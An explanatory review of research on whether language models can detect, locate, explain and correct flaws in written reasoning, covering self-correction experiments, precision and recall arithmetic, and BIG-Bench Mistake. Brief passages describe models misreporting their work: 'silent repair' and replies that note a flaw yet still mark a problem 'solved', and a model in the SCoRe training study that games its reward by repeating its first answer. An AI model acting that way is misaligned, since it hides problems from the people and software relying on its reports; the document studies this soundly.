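# Evidence on language models' ability to find flaws in written reasoning

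## What finding a flaw involves, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model can write a ten-page argument in seconds, while a careful reader may need an afternoon to check it. People have therefore begun asking models to check arguments, mathematical proofs, computer code and scientific papers, some of which models wrote. The practical question is whether anyone should trust a model to find the flaws in these texts.

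A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with a text and why. A *critic* is a model used to write critiques. Finding a flaw takes at least four skills, and a critic can have some of them without the others.

### Four abilities in one short argument

Suppose a memo to a town council runs like this:

1. Last year 100 cyclists in the town went to hospital after a crash, and 80 of them wore helmets.
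2. So four in five of the cyclists who get hurt are wearing a helmet.
3. So riders with helmets get hurt more often than riders without.
4. So the council should stop giving helmets away.

The memo goes wrong at step 3. The 80% means little unless we know what share of all the town's cyclists wear helmets. If 9,000 out of 10,000 do, then 80 of the 9,000 helmeted riders went to hospital, about 9 in every 1,000, compared with 20 of the 1,000 riders without helmets. Helmeted riders would then have gone to hospital less than half as often, the opposite of what the memo concludes.

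*Error detection* is saying whether the memo contains an error. *Error localization* is saying where the error is, here step 3. *Explanation* is saying what is wrong there, namely that the memo compares injured riders with and without helmets but ignores how many of each are on the road. *Correction* is producing a correct version, either by finding out how many cyclists wear helmets and redoing the comparison, or by withdrawing the conclusion because the hospital figures alone do not support it.

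A critic that replies "this is unsound, because 100 crashes are too few to conclude anything" has detected an error and would get full marks on a test that scores only yes or no, even though its reason is bad. A critic could also identify step 3 by elimination, since step 1 is a reported figure and step 2 is a division, and then explain the problem wrongly. Another could explain the problem correctly but be unable to supply the true figure, because the memo doesn't give the number of riders.

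A model can also correct an error without reporting it. A model asked to turn the memo into a speech might drop step 3 and write something sensible, and the council would never learn that its memo was backwards. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) calls this silent repair. In its experiment, a model applies a grading scheme whose categories leave gaps or overlap, and it may answer "none" or "several". If it picks a single category for a case that no category covers, it has silently repaired the scheme.

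*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests for the same gap between noticing and reporting. Its mechanics problems come in pairs, one version solvable and the other physically impossible because of one changed figure or assumption. Every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". When a model failed to reject an impossible problem, Yang and Wang put the reply into one of three classes. In a "noted" reply, the model states the flaw but still returns "solved". In a "misjudged" reply, it runs a check that should have exposed the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion. In an "unexamined" reply, it neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it. The "noted" class is a problem for software built on a model. The model may point out that a gauge reading contradicts the rest of the problem, set the reading aside, solve what remains and mark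 the problem "solved". It has then detected and explained the flaw, and in a way corrected it, but a program that reads only the status field gets no warning.

Researchers divide these abilities differently, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the study divided them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, set four tasks close to the four abilities: say whether a solution contains an error, name the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct it. The model picks the type from a list of nine, such as "calculation error" or "missing step". A choice from a list is easier to score than a free explanation but reveals less about what the model understood. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested correction separately from finding by telling the model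 where the error was. They gave credit for finding an error only if the model named the exact step, so a critic that blamed step 4 of the memo would score nothing.

Papers also use the same terms in different senses. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to faulty requests for recommendations, uses "localization" in its scoring guide to mean identifying the core cause of the problem, which is explanation in the sense above. The guide gives two points for a clear statement of the cause, one for a related but imprecise statement and none for an unrelated one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counts a planted error (one that researchers put into a text on purpose) as detected only if a second model judges that the reviewer's explanation identifies that same error, which is a much stricter standard than detection in a yes-or-no test.

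Most tests of localization look only for the first error, because it is debatable whether later steps that depend on it are also wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collects 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, gives the example of a step that arrives at x = 2 when the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be correct but still use the wrong number.

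### What a critic has to work with

A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. At first, models wrote one mostly because a user asked for the steps, which improved the answers to many problems. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of this training in which the reward depends on something that can be checked objectively, such as whether a proof is correct or a piece of code works. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and such models have since become the norm.

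A reasoning model can try an approach, recheck it and go back before it commits to an answer. Some rechecking therefore happens within the first reply, and findings from experiments on earlier models may not apply. Checkable training rewards exist for mathematics and code, but much less for essays on strategy, so skill at finding flaws in mathematics and code may not extend to such essays.

*External feedback* is information that reaches the model from outside, such as a test result, a tool's output or a person's comment. For the memo, it would be a count of the town's cyclists. In their survey of methods, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) separate feedback that a model produces about its own output from feedback that comes from other trained models, tools, knowledge sources or metrics. Revising an answer without external feedback is usually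 called *intrinsic self-correction*. The distinction matters when reading the experiments because a model that fixes its program after seeing an error message has shown that it can use the message, but not whether it could have found the bug by rereading.

*Ground truth* is the accepted right answer against which researchers score a judgment. Its quality varies widely. Yang and Wang accepted an answer key only when two independent methods of solution agreed to one part in a million. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues relied on people with doctoral-level mathematical training. Three of them marked each solution, and more joined if those three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three out of five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. This is a sensible way to get a reliable key, but it leaves only cases on which experts could agree, and these are probably the clearer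 ones. Keys can also be wrong. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert-level questions, that revised almost half of its items.

A key can also be correct but incomplete. Step 4 of the memo has another weakness. Even if helmeted riders did get hurt more often, the reason might be that they ride on busier roads, in which case taking away their helmets would not help them. If the key lists only the error in step 3, a critic that raises the busy roads is penalized for a valid point. This problem grows with the length of the text, and a scientific paper may have a dozen real weaknesses besides the one a researcher planted.

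### Recall, precision and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of the real flaws that a critic finds. *Precision* is the share of the critic's reported flaws that are real. A *false alarm* is a reported flaw that is not real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the critic flags.

Recall alone can't show that a model is good at finding flaws, because a critic that objects to everything finds every flaw. A test therefore needs sound items among the faulty ones. The 1,800 solutions that Li and colleagues used were all made by inserting an error into a correct solution, so a model that always answered "yes, there is an error" would score very well on their first task. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of checking company accounts, includes clean financial statements for contrast. Its analysis suggests that flagging everything may be the "safe" response for a model asked to look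 for errors. Yang and Wang's pairs also guard against this, because rejecting the solvable version counts as a false alarm.

A critic's usefulness depends on how common flaws are in the material, as well as on its recall and false-alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are flawed, and a critic catches 90% of the flawed claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 45 flawed claims and 95 sound ones, so only 32% of its 140 flags are correct.

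If the same critic reviews 1,000 claims of which 500 are flawed, it catches 450 and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its flags are correct, even though the critic has not changed. The last row of the table covers a set with only 10 flawed claims.

| Flawed claims in 1,000 | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
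| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 108 | 8% |

In general, if a share *p* of the claims are flawed, and the critic has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The calculation is easier in odds. A flag from this critic multiplies the odds that a claim is flawed by *r*/*f*, which is 9. If the odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, a flag raises them to 9 to 19, which is the same 32% probability.

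A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. With 50 flawed claims in 1,000, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 32% to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead lifts it to about 49%. When flaws are rarer, a flag is less reliable, but the absence of a flag is more reliable. In the pile with 50 flawed claims, only 5 of the 860 unflagged claims are flawed. In the pile with 500, one unflagged claim in ten is flawed.

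The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, where recall is called sensitivity and precision is called positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity as stable for practical purposes, while predictive value changes with how common the disease is. It adds that a study's design and population can shift sensitivity as well. The same caveat applies to critics, because errors in a test set may be easier or harder to spot than those that occur naturally, in which case even recall will differ between the two.

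Test sets tend to contain many errors because researchers want to study them. In ProcessBench, the share of faulty solutions ranges from 207 of 400 in the easiest part to 759 of 1,000 in the hardest. For most of their tasks, Tyen and colleagues deliberately drew 85% of their examples from solutions with wrong final answers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of tools that check whether cited references exist, uses sets in which more than half of the entries are faulty. Errors can be much rarer in real material. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger report that an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at a large machine-learning conference in 2025 found 53 with invented citations, about 1%. They compare tools mainly by recall and false-alarm rate, because neither depends on the share of faulty entries, and warn that precision falls sharply at realistic error rates. The same caution applies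 to any precision figure from a test where half the items are faulty.

The term "false-positive rate" is also used in different ways. Kim and colleagues use it in the standard sense, for the share of valid references that a tool wrongly flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) instead takes the flags a reviewer raises on clean copies of papers and reports the share that a panel judges clearly false. On that definition, a reviewer that raises three flags and gets one wrong has a rate of 33%, while a reviewer that raises thirty and gets three wrong has a rate of 10%, though it wastes more of the author's time. Dividing by flags is understandable, because a paper is not a list of separate claims, so nobody can count the sound ones that the reviewer left alone.

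### Which studies answer which question

The studies differ mainly in the source of their ground truth, which determines what each kind can best measure. Experiments in which a model rechecks its own answers give the best evidence on whether a second look helps without new information. Step-by-step solutions in which people have marked the first mistake give the best evidence on how well models locate errors. Errors planted in scientific papers give the cleanest measure of recall on long documents, since the researchers know exactly which errors they inserted. Studies of models that developers have trained as critics can show whether critiques help human reviewers catch more flaws.

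Some experimenters keep an argument fixed and change only what surrounds it, to test whether a model's verdict depends on the argument at all. Audits of published papers are the best guide to precision in real use, because the errors occur at their natural rate and someone has to check what the model flags. Conceptual questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for settling them, though people can still weigh the arguments. On these questions, critics can only be scored against the judgment of experts, so how closely independent experts agree limits how well any critic can score.

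## Experiments in which models recheck their own answers

The easiest way to have a model's answer checked is to ask the same model to look at it again. In 2022 and 2023 several research groups reported that this raised accuracy, in one case by about 15 points. The idea seemed plausible because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding one. For instance, checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving it.

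### The negative result of 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the test on three data sets where others had reported large gains: 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that each require several facts. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question in all three sets. To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

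Researchers prompt the model to answer the question, then to review its answer and write feedback, and then to answer again with that feedback in view. Each further round repeats the last two steps, so two rounds take five calls to the model.

In one test, GPT-3.5 had to work out how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in all. When then prompted to find problems with this answer, it replied that it had made a mistake in calculating Terry's spending. On a problem about party bags, GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice, and the same prompt led it to correct the total.

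The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column comes from a version of the experiment that used the answer key.

| Model | Data set | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
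| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | |

GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved after one review, so the model must have abandoned at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wrong options, many of which look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

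The stronger models' accuracy drops only slightly, and the samples are small. GPT-4-Turbo's drop from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K is a difference of three questions out of 200. It scored 91.0% after each round when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct instead of asking it to report serious problems. No wording that Huang and colleagues tried raised either GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 above its first score. For the stronger models, the evidence that rechecking fails to help is better than the evidence that it does harm.

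The last column of the table explains the earlier gains. In that version, as in the earlier groups' experiments, a program checked each answer against the key and ended the process as soon as the answer was right. The model was therefore asked to revise only wrong answers and never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Using the answer key to limit revision to wrong answers can raise a model's score a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 at first missed 24.2% of the questions. If it had picked at random among the untried options after each miss, it would have fixed a quarter of its misses in one round and half in two, for a score of about 88%. With the key and its own reviews, it scored 89.7%, so about 12 of the 14 points it gained could have come from the key.

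### Other ways to spend the same effort

Rechecking takes extra calls to the model. A user could instead use those calls to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It works well when a model's right answers agree and its wrong answers vary.

Huang and colleagues compared voting among separate answers with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers before answering again. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was right on 76.7% of GSM8K problems. Three copies debating for one round produced six responses and scored 83.2%, while a vote among six separate answers scored 85.3%. After a second round, the debate had used nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Voting accounts for the debate's gain over a single answer, and the critiques seem to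 have added nothing.

Voting is limited too, because it can't remove errors that a model repeats across attempts. If each answer is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, at least two of three answers are right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is 86% for GPT-3.5 here. Its actual score with three answers was 82.5%, so it must have repeated some errors. A good critic would be most useful for catching those repeated errors.

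A badly written first prompt can also make rechecking look better than it is. The Self-Refine paper reported a large gain from rechecking on a task that asks for a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. Its first prompt did not clearly require every concept, and the model got this requirement only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, coverage of the concepts rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after correction. When they put the full instruction into the first prompt, coverage started at 81.8% and fell to 75.1% after correction.

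*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature up to May 2024 for the same faults. For each experiment, the survey checks whether the first answer was the best the model could give with the information available at the correction step. If a system lets the model search the web only while it revises, a gain may only show that searching helps. Several of the best-known positive results came from experiments that failed this test or used the answer key. The survey concludes that no major work had shown a model improving its answers on general tasks, under fair conditions, using feedback it was prompted to write itself.

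The survey also found that correction can work when an answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each person's birthplace separately. Correction can also work when a task has an obvious test, such as whether a sentence contains five required words. Reliable external feedback helps too, such as error messages from running the model's code. Models can also be trained to correct their answers, though many of the methods Kamoi and colleagues reviewed needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

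In their reading, models could usually revise an answer well once they had reliable feedback on what was wrong, but producing that feedback was hard. They recommend scoring the feedback directly as well as checking whether the final answer improved.

### Puzzles with a perfect checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on puzzles for which a simple program can check any proposed solution with certainty. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem disguised with unfamiliar names for the actions.

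GPT-4 proposed a solution, and then either GPT-4 itself or the program checked it. If the checker rejected the solution, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to 15 rounds. In another variant, GPT-4 received only the original question again, with no feedback or history, until the program accepted an answer. Each task had 100 puzzles, and the table gives the number solved.

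| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only right or wrong | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking failed because GPT-4 flagged right answers about as often as wrong ones. On graph colouring, it flagged 93.5% of the wrong solutions (its recall) and 95.8% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate), so a flag gave no information about whether a solution was correct. On Mystery Blocksworld, the figures were 99.5% and 97.1%. GPT-4's verdicts there were still correct 79.6% of the time because most of the plans it checked were wrong.

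Blocksworld was the only task on which self-checking helped. There, GPT-4 flagged 81% of the wrong plans and only 15% of the right ones. It was about as good at checking answers on the Game of 24, where it flagged 90% of the wrong ones and 21% of the right ones, but its score went down. So few of its first answers were right that the loop mostly stopped on wrong ones. About 95 of every 100 first attempts were wrong, and at these rates GPT-4 would accept about 10 of those and 4 of the 5 right ones.

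GPT-4's written critiques were also poor. In graph colouring, it cited links that did not exist in the network. In the Game of 24, it sometimes computed that an expression equals 24 and then marked it wrong, which suggests that its verdicts did not always follow from its calculations.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback hardly matters, and that the gains come from many guesses and a reliable checker. Their results support this on three of the four tasks. On Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 87 puzzles when told its first error, compared with 60 when told only that its answer was wrong and 68 when it made fresh attempts. Specific, correct critiques helped there, perhaps because GPT-4 was already close to a solution and could use the hint.

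### Missing knowledge, missing the error and failing to look

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, because it rereads the step and accepts it despite having that knowledge, or because it never rereads the step. These failures call for different remedies, since a reminder to check one's work cannot supply missing knowledge. The prompts in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included an instruction to recheck, so a failure to reread can't explain those results.

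Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to isolate the failure to look. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which turns are the user's and which are its own. Tsui put the same error in either place. In one version the user's message contains the question "What is 1 + 1?" followed by the claim that the answer is 3, and the model responds. In the other, the question comes from the user, but the model's own reply already begins with the claim, and the model carries on from there. If the model corrects the error in the user's message and leaves it alone in its own reply, it evidently has the knowledge. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

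blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The test covers 286 trivial questions like the one above, 1,313 word problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder mathematical problems with errors from real model solutions. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own reply as when it came from another source.

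For Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, the average was 41.4%. The gap was widest on the trivial questions, where the model reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

When Tsui added "Wait" straight after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the word problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" helped less, at about 60%.

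Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example conversations that developers use to turn a raw model into a chatbot contain mostly polished answers. In all five sets Tsui examined, the typical example had no word like "wait" or "hold on" that signals a change of mind. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained a small open model on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all of them non-mathematical. On the word problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so a little of the improvement in the ratio between the two comes from that drop rather than from better self-correction.

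The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't measure the share of a model's real mistakes that it could fix if it looked for them. Tsui also ran a test on mistakes that three small models had made themselves. When shown their own mistakes as if a user had made them, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to catch. The test can't show whether the models left the other 90% or so uncorrected because they lacked the knowledge or because they overlooked the error. So for small models at least, a failure to look probably accounts for a minority of naturally occurring mistakes.

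The design also changes both who wrote the error and where it appears. An error in the user's message is followed by a new turn in which the model has to respond, whereas an error in the model's own reply may come at a point where the reply already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of authorship and position. Either way, anyone who wants a model to criticize its own text can take the simple precaution of pasting the text into a new conversation as something to review.

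### What training changed

Most of the models discussed so far had no special training in rechecking. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Google's Gemini models to make two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they used a fixed prompt to warn the model that there might be an error and ask it to rewrite its solution, without revealing whether the attempt was right.

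Simpler training methods had failed. When the researchers trained a model on examples of successful corrections, it learned to make few changes or none. When they rewarded only a correct second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this strategy earned as much reward as real correction, so the model had no incentive to learn the harder skill of correcting itself.

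SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model, so that it still makes mistakes it can practise correcting. The second stage rewards each correct attempt and adds a bonus for progress, α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 when both attempts are right or both are wrong.

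Before SCoRe training, the model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones on its second attempt at 500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it corrected 29 and spoiled 7, and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The headline gain of 15.6 percentage points is the difference between the earlier loss of 11.2 and the later gain of 4.4, and most of it comes from the model spoiling fewer right answers. Corrections increased only modestly, from 23 of 237 wrong first answers to 29 of 200. They increased more on programming problems, from 7.9% of all problems before training to 15.2% after.

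Kumar and colleagues also compared rechecking with voting, using the same amount of computation for each. Voting among 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while correcting each of 16 solutions once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Rechecking can therefore beat voting alone, but the training relied on a program that checked whether each answer was right.

Reasoning models now recheck their answers within a single reply. In Tsui's test, their blind spot was small, and in some cases negative. Qwen3-32B, an open model whose long reasoning users can switch on or off, averaged 4.5% on problems with an error in its own reply with reasoning off, and 89.4% with it on.

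Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model begin a solution, had another model corrupt one detail (changing an overtime rate of 1.2 to 1.5, say), and then let the original model finish. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Nemo fell from 87.7% to 9.3%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and some of its solutions explicitly corrected the error. The reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Some models, mainly larger ones, could thus recover from errors without reasoning training, and the training appears to have strengthened this ability.

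### Interference in the middle of a chain of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made the most thorough test of this kind. They took nine open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and collected 600 mathematical, 231 scientific and 326 logical problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and interfered with it in one of seven ways. The model then continued from there eight times, and it counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

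The models nearly always recovered from the interference. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and interference early in the chain did more damage than interference late. In a further test with up to five wrong steps in a row, the two strongest models still got more than 99% right.

The models needed extra text to recover, which added expense and time. The table shows how much the length of the chain of thought changed for the smallest model and for QwQ-32B, one of the strongest.

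| Interference | Smallest model | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes one correct step | +14% | +8% |
| Another model rewords all the reasoning so far | −37% | −44% |
| A Wikipedia passage replaces the current step | +665% | +167% |
| Random characters fill the current step | +111% | +6% |
| Another model adds a wrong step | +32% | +16% |
| A false mathematical fact appears | +66% | +18% |
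| The start of reasoning about an unrelated topic appears | +146% | +35% |

Models usually began to recover from an interference by expressing doubt. In one case, a passage about slavery and the Constitution replaced a step in a number puzzle. The model wrote that the passage had nothing to do with its problem and went back to the two-digit number. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning express doubt. The share jumped right after an interference and returned to normal within about five sentences.

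Rewording the reasoning had the opposite effect. It kept the content but removed most of the hedging, leaving only about 7% of sentences expressing doubt. The models continued just as confidently and in most cases wrote much less. Their accuracy fell more consistently than under any other interference, although the reworded reasoning contained no planted error. The rewording apparently made the models less likely to check for errors.

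It is less clear how much of the recovery is due to doubt. Chains that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than the others. Adding "Wait" after the interference had worked well on models without reasoning training, but it usually raised the reasoning models' recovery rate by only a few points, partly because recovery rates were already high. It added 20 points when the interference was an unrelated topic inserted early in the chain. The model's ability mattered more than doubt. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it took over a chain that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model recovered 67% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B. von Recum and colleagues also found that reasoning models are much better than GPT-4 at locating the first mistake in someone else's solution.

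### How much of the claim still stands

Training can teach a model to make useful second attempts, and reasoning models routinely notice and repair errors while working, at least in mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The general claim that models cannot self-correct is therefore out of date.

If a model has had no training in rechecking, asking it to look again usually gives it no new information about the problem and may hint that something is wrong. The critique it then writes is weak evidence of a flaw. Anyone who adds a rechecking step should compare it with using the same number of calls to generate separate answers and take a vote.

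It is still unclear how well reasoning models can find the errors that remain in their finished answers. The interference experiments used errors from outside, in problems the models were known to be able to solve. A reasoning model's finished answer has already been through its own checks, so any remaining errors are ones those checks missed. They may come from missing knowledge, or from a bad assumption that looks fine on every rereading. The high recovery rates are weak evidence about such errors, and another check by the same model seems least likely to help with them. The closest measurement is Tsui's 4.3% to 10.8% on natural mistakes, but that comes from small models without reasoning training, and the figure for a strong reasoning model could be quite different.

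## Tests of finding the first mistake in step-by-step reasoning

When a model fails to improve its own answer, it may have missed the mistake, or found it and failed to fix it. Researchers can separate these two failures by giving a model a finished solution and asking it only to name the first wrong step. People have already marked that step, so researchers can score the reply exactly.

### BIG-Bench Mistake

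Tyen and colleagues built an early test of this kind, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote to five types of puzzle. In word sorting, the solver puts words in alphabetical order. In tracking shuffled objects, it follows who holds what through a series of swaps. In logical deduction, it works out an order from clues. In multistep arithmetic, it evaluates a long expression, and in Dyck languages, it closes a string of brackets in the right order.

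These tasks don't require expert knowledge. In four of them, at least three people without special training marked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the Dyck languages task, a program did most of the marking.

In one item, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It compared first letters, then the second letters of the two words that begin with "p". At step 4 it left out "hypochlorite", giving the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. At step 5 it gave all four words in the right order. The first mistake is therefore at step 4, although the final answer is right. At least 39 of the 45 logical-deduction solutions with right answers also contain a marked mistake that a check of the final answer alone would miss.

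GPT-4 scored highest of the five models that Tyen and colleagues tested, but its scores were low. It identified the first mistake, or correctly said there was none, 39.8% of the time when it judged the whole solution at once, 52.9% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step, and 43.4% when it also reasoned in writing about each step. Adding written reasoning to the verdicts raised its score on the shuffled objects task from 65.3% to 90.7% but cut its score on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%.

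Checking step by step also made the models more likely to reject sound solutions, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. A critic that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps would pass a sound 5-step solution 77% of the time, but a sound 25-step solution only 28% of the time. Most of this harm doesn't show up in the overall scores because the test contains so few sound solutions (6 out of 300 in logical deduction).

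Tyen and colleagues then used the marked locations to help PaLM 2 repair its own solutions. They deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, had the model rewrite that step until it wrote something different, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%. The procedure also made up to 11% of the originally correct answers wrong.

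They conclude that models can correct mistakes but cannot find them. The comparison with random restarts does show that knowing the location helps a great deal, but "can correct" is generous, since most wrong answers stayed wrong in every task. The model received no explanation of its error and was not even told that it had made one, so the experiment measures how well it does on a fresh attempt from the right place. A critique that explained the error might have helped more.

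In simulations with mistake finders of varying accuracy, corrections fixed more answers than they spoiled in most tasks once the finder identified the right step about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4's best overall score was below that range.

### The 2026 rerun

von Recum and colleagues gave the same test to reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of solutions for which each model gave the right location. The model o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

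| Task | Average steps | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, verdict on each step | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 64.3 |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 66.7 | 88.7 |

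The gains are large, but the test conditions differed. GPT-4's whole-solution scores are from 2023, when it was given three worked examples first. The reasoning models were given none, which if anything favours GPT-4. But reading the whole solution at once was not GPT-4's best method. On Dyck languages, o3's lead shrinks from 72 points to 44 if GPT-4 judges each step.

Reasoning training seems to matter most for longer solutions. The open model Qwen3-30B comes in two versions, one trained to reason at length and one not. They scored almost the same on the two tasks with about five steps (76.4% against 76.0% on arithmetic, for instance). The reasoning version did much better on tasks with longer solutions, scoring 38.1% against 15.2% on Dyck languages and 50.8% against 2.8% on word sorting.

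On word sorting, no model that von Recum and colleagues tested beat o3's 64.3%, even though o3 should easily be able to put a dozen words in order. The difficulty is probably in deciding what counts as a mistake. For example, a reader could take the missing "hypochlorite" for shorthand, since the word reappears one step later. The human markers followed written guidelines on such cases, while o3 had to apply its own standard.

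Some of the remaining errors on other tasks may come from mistakes in the answer key. Several very different reasoning models scored 90% to 91% on arithmetic, which would be surprising if their errors had unrelated causes. At least 17 of the 300 arithmetic solutions have a wrong final answer but no marked mistake, so a model that flagged a step in one of them would lose the point.

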